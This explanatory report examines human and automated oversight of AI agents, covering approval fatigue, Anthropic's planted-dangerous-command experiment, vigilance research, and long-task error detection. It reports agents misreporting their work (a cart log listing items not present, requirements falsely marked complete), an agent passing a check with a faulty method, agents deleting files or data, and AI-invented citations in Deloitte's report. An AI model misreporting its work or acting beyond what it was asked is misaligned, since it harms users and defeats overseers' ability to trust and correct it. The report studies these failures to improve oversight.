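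The human comments did differ in content. About 26% of those on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or only glancing at an error message, so the number of comments is a poor measure of oversight of agents. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which may explain some of the difference.

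Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 reviewers in 31 countries, and 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. The reviewers were willing to accept AI-authored work, but they wanted a limited change with a stated reason, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the review or reject the change.

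Other repository studies that Rahman and colleagues summarise had mixed results. Zhong and colleagues found in 278,790 review conversations that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code, but He and colleagues found no difference at their company. Afroz and colleagues followed 294 projects and estimated that they merged an 18% smaller share of one-time contributors' pull requests than they otherwise would have. Maintainers may be turning strangers away to save time, or the quality of strangers' work may have fallen. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular repositories, and 74% of those policies require human involvement.

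An employee who reviews colleagues' work can't turn it away as easily as an open-source maintainer can. In the open-source projects, some of the harm from scarce review may fall on newcomers whose good changes nobody accepts. In a company, scarce review is more likely to lead to silent approvals.

### From code written to software released

If people limit the later stages of software production, AI should increase the amount of code written more than the number of products finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside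 the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | After adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits thus became a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25 at each stage of production. This number describes how easily one input can stand in for the other, with zero meaning not at all. If both inputs have equal weight (a simplification for illustration), an elasticity of 0.25 gives

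output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work that arrives from AI and H is the human effort at that stage. When both equal 1, output is 1. Tripling A raises it to only 1.24, and even unlimited AI output can't raise it above 1.26. If the company also doubles H, output goes up to 2.31. So at this elasticity, once AI's output has tripled, extra human effort is worth far more than extra code.

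The human effort in the model includes combining the changes and deciding when a version is ready, as well as review, so the estimates do not isolate the delay that reviewers cause. Counting releases also gives large and small ones equal weight, so it would miss a team that packs twice as many features into each version. The data come mainly from public projects, which may work differently from companies. He and colleagues had no release records, so it remains unknown whether their company's customers received close to twice as much new software.

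Adding reviewers would not remove every limit. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them.

### Outside software engineering

Anthropic's figures on its own workforce include staff who don't write software. By August 2026, its employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Each salesperson closed more sales, and the company processed more contracts. Output also rose among the staff who pay suppliers, the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week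 to read everything their agents produce.

Employees have responded by building tools that track what the agents are doing. Wilmers and colleagues call this meta-work, a category that also includes managing other agents, writing standing instructions and checking output. *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (Neely, 2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of the company's agent sessions in six months. Because this figure counts sessions, it doesn't measure how many hours people spend managing agents. The median employee's time in meetings also rose, by 20% in a year, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

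Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude came from agents waiting for a person. However, Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic's report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Neely adds that measuring idle time by the clock counts a person who goes home for the night as a bottleneck. An agent that waits until morning may make almost no difference to the company unless the wait delays work that somebody needs.

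Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it makes the agents and its staff know them well. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers a wider range of firms, with 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Their accounts can show how a company rearranged its work, but not what share of errors its reviewers catch.

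All this is weak evidence about checking compared with the software studies, because people could process more contracts whether they read each one carefully or hardly at all.

The software company's experience only partly applies to an accounts department. If invoices triple and the number of reviewers grows by half, each reviewer will also have twice as many to check. But the software company could let a third of its changes through without human review, and developers could undo a bad change. A company that has paid the wrong supplier has to persuade that supplier to return the money. And if its rules require a signature on every payment, the extra load will show only in how quickly people sign.

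## Why people approve actions without checking them

A user who clicks "yes" on an approval prompt within a second or two may be skipping the check, or the action may be so simple that a glance is enough. The same is true of someone who signs three invoices a minute.

The actions agents ask to take need their own check, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code that a reviewer later reads. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

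### What an approval rate leaves out

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That sounds careless, but most of the requests are probably safe, and approving a safe request is the right decision. The approval rate depends on three things:

approval rate = 1 − (harmless share × share of harmless requests refused) − (dangerous share × detection rate)

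If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, raising the share of dangerous requests that users catch from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Users also refuse harmless requests, for example when they want the agent to do the task another way, and these refusals would hide such a small change. So a user who approves 97% of requests may be catching all of the dangerous ones or none of them.

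The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may well read plans more closely, as Anthropic suggests, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. For example, a user might reject a plan because it is too elaborate, an objection that wouldn't apply to a command that lists the files in a folder.

Users' settings are better evidence of why people don't check actions. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. These users have chosen not to receive requests, rather than overlooking them.

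### One dangerous command in each session

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous. For this purpose Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They knew that the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.)

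Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The company's automated check, auto mode, uses an AI classifier to decide whether an action may go ahead. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers had refused.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They missed most of the commands even early on, so fatigue does not explain most of the failure. If they had kept up the 17% rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline either. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful to begin with.

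With so many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is less clear how well the result applies to ordinary work. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they would have lost nothing if a database was deleted. A developer whose own project is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and is more likely to know which files matter. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

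Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its subscription plans. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also omits how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

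An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly answers the last objection. In 10,000 actions from the company's own use of Claude Code, the version of the check it describes blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, but it let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions. The post calls switching to the check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The comparison with the testers therefore favours the check over people as they usually behave, but is little evidence that it does better than people who read every prompt.

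### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a business's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

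These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose six in every 10,000 sessions are seriously harmful in each mode, and all six are flagged. If the safety systems flag 95 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. The announcement doesn't give the actual flagging rates.

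Users who choose different modes may also do different work, which could bias the session data in either direction. Someone changing a live system may insist on manual approval because the work is dangerous, and would then have more serious accidents in either mode. People who choose auto mode may leave their agents alone on longer and riskier jobs. The experiment avoids this problem because the testers and the check judged the same commands. Its evidence that people miss dangerous requests is therefore much stronger than the evidence from the session data that auto mode prevents harm.

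### Losing attention during a long watch

Psychologists had reasons to expect such misses decades before coding agents existed. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They missed more signals as each watch went on, despite extensive training and strong motivation to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

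Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a clock-like dial in small jumps, about one a second, and report the occasional double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. The same pattern appeared in many later experiments and is the basis of Bainbridge's half-hour limit on monitoring.

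Researchers still disagree about what gets worse. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of experiments, discusses several possibilities. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may see it as well as before but want more evidence before reporting it. They may also look away or daydream for a while. Observers often become more reluctant to report signals, but the evidence that they become less able to see them is disputed. An invoice reviewer who has become reluctant to report problems notices an odd bank account but lets it pass, while one who is daydreaming doesn't notice it.

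Mackworth's task is more like monitoring an agent on the loop than answering its prompts. His signals disappeared quickly, like a line scrolling off the screen in an agent's activity log, whereas an approval prompt stays until somebody responds. According to the National Academies chapter, people detect fewer signals when the surrounding events come faster, so a fast agent should be particularly hard to watch. The testers had to answer each prompt, so a long watch probably explains less of their behavior.

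### Missing what is rare

Airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss things that seldom appear, even though they can look at an image for as long as they like. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in a search task, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and adds that searchers sometimes get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly.

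As agents improve, then, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, but fewer errors may still get through overall. In 1,000 of Wolfe's images, people would miss 35 of 500 targets when half the images contain one, but only 3 of 10 when 1% do. In the earlier invoice example, the gain disappeared only because the share of missed errors rose by the same factor by which errors fell.

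Some of these misses may happen because people's minds wander, as they do during a long watch. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 people's searches for a letter T among Ls. Each person did 1,420 searches, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of them. After one in four searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Minds wandered more when the target was rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained most of the additional misses. Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that it explains the whole effect, partly because some of the analyses only narrowly favoured that explanation.

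Rarity may also help explain why people did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

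More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were out of bounds, whereas each of the 1,053 testers saw one planted command in a whole session. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, and the whole study took about eleven minutes. Approvals varied by type of action, with 30 of the 34 participants approving an unrequested call to the airport but only 7 approving a public post saying that the user was travelling. People evidently don't approve everything an agent proposes, at least when the session is short and they can understand the request.

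### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In the classic experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and found the bias in experts as well as beginners.

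Approval prompts encourage this bias because they show the agent's choice before the user has formed an opinion. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it first. They also describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

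Relying on a machine is sometimes reasonable. If an agent's requests are fine 999 times in 1,000 and the worst outcome is a lost draft, investigating each one would waste time. Reliance becomes a bias when better evidence is available and the person doesn't check it. A reviewer who approves the $45,000 invoice because the three-way match succeeded, without opening the purchasing policy, shows this bias.

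Sometimes the prompt doesn't give users enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports evidently involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script. Some users who approve a harmful action have therefore read the request and still couldn't have known it was harmful. Because people filed these reports after something went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often prompts prevent harm.

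### The habit of clicking yes

People were dismissing dialog boxes long before they used AI agents. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed different versions of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it without thinking. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people pay attention to or understand the permissions a phone app requests during installation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites both studies and adds a difficulty specific to agents, which is that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it.

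With each harmless prompt, the user learns that clicking "yes" lets the work continue and that reading first makes no difference. After enough prompts, the user responds to the familiar box without reading it. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. In the rare-target effect, by contrast, people search the image but still miss the target.

Some users notice it in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests:

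| What they said | Share |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more carefully | 77% |
| They read requests carefully | 48% |
| They skim requests | 34% |
| They have become less careful over time | 34% |
| They approve by default | 21% |

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a fast agent. The strategy in the first row of the table is sensible because nobody can study every request. But it works only if people notice which requests are risky, and most of the 1,053 testers approved a command that should have stood out. People also probably overstate how carefully they check.

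*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if each prompt uses up some attention, a system that prompts users more often can be less safe. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session and one of the last is dangerous. Based on the testers' results, a user asked to approve all 100 has roughly a 5% chance of stopping the dangerous one. A user asked to approve only ten should be about as alert as a tester early in a session, with roughly a 17% chance of stopping the dangerous action if it is among the ten. Prompting less often is then safer if the dangerous action has more than a 29% chance (5 divided by 17) of being among the ten.

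But fewer prompts don't guarantee more care. Another group in Yan's experiment first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for whole categories of action, such as spending money, and mostly chose "ask". They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the rules determined which actions this group saw and some of its members joined after random assignment had ended.

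### What training can change

Training can teach people to recognize a dangerous command, but it is much less effective at getting them to check for one. Mackworth found that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect on the decline in their performance. Klein and Feltmate report that feedback on their performance, a half-hour break or even a telephone call reduced or eliminated that decline.

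Practice helps in some conditions. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment in which people who practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, then performed stably throughout the watch. In other experiments, people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when the signals became rare. Such practice should work best when the signals look alike, for example when each one is a forbidden file name. But an agent can do damage in too many ways for a person to learn them all by repetition.

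Experience alone doesn't solve the problem of rare targets, which affects even experienced radiologists and security officers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn". According to Parasuraman and Manzey, training doesn't prevent automation bias either. It can still teach people where to find independent evidence, but that helps only if they check it.

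Warning people about accidents may do little to stop them from approving actions out of habit. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, and those who approve freely may see more go wrong. But the result doesn't support relying on a course about agent accidents.

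Teaching a specific routine, such as inspecting diffs, is more promising. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. But the developers who inspect diffs may already be the careful ones, so the survey can't show that teaching the routine would make others careful.

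Training is most clearly useful when people don't understand what they are approving. Someone who learns to read shell commands can recognise one that deletes a folder. But if the approval prompt shows only the name of a script, even an expert has to open the script to find out what it does.

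## Why errors in long agent tasks are hard to find

A fully attentive reviewer can read much of what an agent did and still approve a bad result. This is most likely in long tasks, where one wrong step can be hard to spot among dozens of correct ones.

### Small error rates over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore has about a 61% chance of completing a 50-step run without an error (0.99⁵⁰).

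| Steps done right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

The 61% figure holds only if errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. If errors clustered, so that one 50-step run in ten contained five wrong steps and the other nine contained none, the agent would still get 99% of its steps right, but 90% of its runs would be free of error. Agents also notice and repair some of their mistakes, and some wrong steps do no harm. The figure therefore illustrates how quickly small risks add up, but real agents may do better or worse.

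Reviewers still face this problem when the agent makes fewer errors. If an agent averages one error in every two 50-step runs, a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong steps and mistakenly questions 2% of good ones will raise an average of 0.4 justified objections and about one unjustified objection per run. That is about five false alarms for every two real errors caught. After enough false alarms, a reviewer could reasonably stop following up every small doubt.

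Errors also spread to later steps. If an agent opens an outdated purchasing policy at step 3 of a 50-step task and follows it correctly from then on, the remaining 47 steps are consistent with one another and with the final result. A reviewer who opens five of the 50 steps at random has a one in ten chance of seeing step 3, the one that needs correcting.

### A record too long to read

Reading every step is often impractical. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in total, to produce an answer of two city names. Reading those messages would take about half an hour.

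So developers provide summaries, but a summary can leave out the decisive step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, add that the system that acted may also write the explanation and the confidence statement that justify its action. They examined 63 papers and other public documents on agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, but a check independent of the agent was clearly visible in only 4. (Some of the systems may have checks that the documents don't describe, and the sample was not designed to be representative.)

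*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), written mostly by Microsoft Research staff, reports three studies of how people check such records. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. It lists its steps with summaries and screenshots, and users can edit its plan or take over the browser. Each study had twelve participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some knowledge of agents.

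In one study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical trouble, 16 ended with a wrong result despite the person's involvement. The easiest task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and only one of nine attempts failed. In that attempt, the participant had added two side dishes, and the agent's log recorded three items in the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two items.

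### Omissions and unstated assumptions

Another task was to find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and half of the ten attempts failed. In most of the failures, the agent had not scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section. Every recipe on the resulting list could be a tuna appetizer, so checking each one would not reveal that others were missing. To find the missing recipes, a reviewer has to search the website, which is the work the agent was supposed to do for them. One participant in a later study could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

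Participants did worst when they asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of twelve attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

The question also had no single answer because it left out details that affect the price. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted to handle it differently. Washington State residents also pay a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

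These people were checking work they had requested themselves. A reviewer in a company often checks work that somebody else requested, and knows even less about what that person wanted. If a manager tells an agent to pay all overdue invoices but forgets to mention a dispute with one supplier, an accounts clerk who doesn't know about the dispute may review the payments and find them all correct.

### Errors that look like good work

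People often judge how careful a colleague has been from small signs, such as spelling mistakes, missing sections or a hesitant explanation. AI output usually lacks these signs, even when it is wrong. For their next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays of an agent's finished work and asked participants whether the agent's answer was right. The first showed the agent's actions as a flowchart. The second presented the answer as text with links to supporting screenshots. The third listed the task's requirements, ticked off those the agent had met, and stated the assumptions it had made.

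When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list of requirements. They took longest with the list, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Several participants explained that they accepted a wrong answer because the agent had gone about the job sensibly. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". But an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong number. A flowchart shows the steps the agent took, but not that it misread a page.

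### A better display and more confidence

The researchers then added the list of requirements and assumptions to Magentic-UI's full record and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

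| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

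The new display did not help people catch more errors. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with or without it, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. With the new display, they found errors about 15% faster but were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. That confidence could do harm at work, where a reviewer who felt less sure might ask a colleague for help.

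The green check marks may have contributed, because a display built from an agent's record repeats the errors in that record. The researchers prepared the marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent falsely reported as complete got a check mark.

The study had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a moderate improvement or decline in accuracy. Its conditions were also unusual, because errors were common, participants knew to look for them, and they could use the web freely. Many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in daily work. The 54% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for similar tasks at work, where inattention and the habit of trusting the machine cause people to miss more errors.

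### Fruit flies and the right number

A correct answer can also hide a faulty method. Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test whether agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a scientifically acceptable way. In one task, the agent had to use tracking data from videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off. It had to average each fly's speed first, then average across the group.

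The agent passed because its numbers fell within the permitted range. The team didn't learn until they reviewed its procedure that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. If three flies move at speeds of 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4, which is also the speed of the middle fly. An agent that happens to pick that fly gets the right answer, but on the next set of videos it may pick one that moves at 2 or 6 and get the wrong answer.

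Passi and Singh call this kind of check *post-hoc auditing*, which means reconstructing an agent's actions after it has finished. Someone found the error here by examining the method as well as the result. Passi and Singh warn against asking the agent for an explanation instead, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

*Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent while it works, when there may still be time to stop it. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, showed them a quick check that could be used this way, although his team normally examined runs afterwards. The agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, the agent has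 probably used the wrong data.

This check takes seconds, but it can miss a shift of one frame. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the neighbouring frame. The program runs without an error message, the lines still alternate, and the graph looks plausible. To catch the shift, someone would have to compare individual labels with the video, or know that this mistake is common and look for it in the code.

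*Steering* means setting the agent's limits and telling it how to proceed before the work starts. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much to tell it. Brief instructions left the agent to choose more of the method itself, and it did slightly worse with them in one small experiment. Detailed instructions cost more to run, and one researcher worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the test. A business doesn't need to worry about making the task too easy, but somebody still has to know the method well enough to write it down. An instruction to average each fly separately would have given a reviewer a specific step to check.

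These observations come from one laboratory, so we can't estimate from them how often agents make such errors or how often scientists miss them. But they show why even an expert may need to check more than the final number.

### When nobody learns who was right

Reviewers could improve if they found out which of their decisions were wrong. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how this learning can fail. In its example, a doctor uses a machine's advice to decide whether patients need a biopsy (the removal of tissue for testing). The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only by ordering the biopsy.

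Suppose the machine recommends 100 biopsies, and the doctor orders 60 and overrules the other 40. If 20 of the patients who went without a biopsy had cancer, the machine was right about them, but the doctor can't learn this from the 60 biopsy results. The doctor may find out much later, when a patient becomes ill, or never. But when the machine advises against a biopsy and the doctor orders one anyway, the doctor learns from the result which of them was right.

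In the model, the doctor chooses what seems best for each patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the doctor may then regularly overrule the machine without ever settling whether it is better. The doctor may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. So people who keep overruling a good machine may never have seen the evidence that would change their minds. They don't necessarily dislike machines, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) points out.

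The model concerns single yes-or-no decisions, but incomplete feedback is just as much of a problem in an accounts department. A supplier will soon complain if a reviewer blocks a valid invoice, but has less reason to complain about being paid twice, so a reviewer who approves a duplicate may hear nothing. Over the years, the reviewer is corrected for being too strict but seldom for being too lenient, and can reasonably conclude that the agent needs less checking. The company can correct this only by investigating some approved payments that nobody has complained about.

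### When the pair does worse than its better half

Adding a person to an AI system can make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on the person's results when the person was better than the AI, but tended to fall short of the AI's results when the AI was better. The combination also tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, and had more potential for gains when creating content.

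A reviewer corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. The pair beats the AI alone only if

error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of right answers spoiled

If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, accuracy rises by 5 points. The reviewer can therefore spoil up to 5.6% of the agent's right answers before the pair becomes less accurate than the agent alone. If the agent is wrong only 2% of the time, that limit falls to about 1%. Even a good reviewer may spoil more than the limit when the agent is very reliable. The risk is lower if the reviewer sends doubtful work back for another look instead of overwriting it, because a false alarm then takes time but doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer.

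Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several newer studies in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. This doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, because beating the agent is easier than beating the better of the two, and because many of these agents failed at tasks that people can do. Working together also creates new errors. In one test cited in the paper, communication between real users and agents went wrong in 65% of cases.

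The outcome also depends on who makes the final decision. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the automated check and the human testers would together have stopped 943 of 1,053 commands if either could block one, six more than the check alone would have stopped. But if a person could also have overruled the check, the total might have been far lower.

### The footnotes in Deloitte's report

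In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the rules and IT system the department uses to enforce jobseekers' obligations. The contract was worth A$440,000 (Newsday, 2025), and the final report was 237 pages long (Fortune, 2025). The report cited books and articles that did not exist and attributed words to a judge that do not appear in the court's orders.

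The department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code. Deloitte's staff also used AI for finishing work, according to a letter from the firm released by the Department of Finance (2025). They had chat tools shorten a summary of a court case, and complete and format a list of sources and draft citations. Although these tools were not agents, the staff faced the same problem as an agent's reviewers, because the errors looked like finished work.

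People checked the report at least twice. Deloitte said in its letter that staff reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but not all. Three days before the report's date, an official emailed Deloitte a list of formatting problems, including broken web links and misplaced page numbers (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The citations for the invented books and articles had no web links, so clicking on every link would not have exposed them.

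The errors came to light because Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed them. On 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the report's date, a journalist sent the department questions about the sources. Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar, had confirmed that two books the report attributed to her didn't exist. Rudge knew the field, but someone checking only the format of the references would have seen a real scholar, a real publisher and a believable title.

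Finding the errors before publication would have required four kinds of check:

| Question | What to open | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The publisher's catalogue or the journal's contents page | Crawford's two invented books |
| Are the details right? | The source's first page or a court database | Two authors with their first names swapped, and a case number belonging to an unrelated migration case |
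| Does the quotation appear there? | The judge's orders | A passage credited to paragraphs 25 and 26 of orders that have no such paragraphs |
| Does the source support the claim? | The full article | An article on conditions attached to welfare, cited in support of software design principles |

The report had at least 138 footnotes. Confirming that the sources exist would take about eleven and a half hours at five minutes each. Checking whether they support the report's claims would take 69 hours at half an hour each, or nearly two weeks of one person's work. That is a lot to add at the end of a project, but the A$440,000 contract could have covered it. When the department later went through the sources, it recorded in a spreadsheet whether each one existed and matched its citation, but the spreadsheet had no column for whether the source supported the claim.

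Deloitte's staff may have had a much quicker option. They had given the tool what the letter calls the complete source list, so they could have checked the finished footnotes for works that were not on it. They could also have checked the shortened case summary against the original for new quotations. Both checks would have worked only if the original material was sound and somebody had kept it. The department's officials couldn't have done either, because they didn't have the earlier versions. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also shows that Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling the client about its use of AI.

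A competent reviewer could have found the errors. In October 2025 Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm refunded part of the fee and issued a corrected report, but maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

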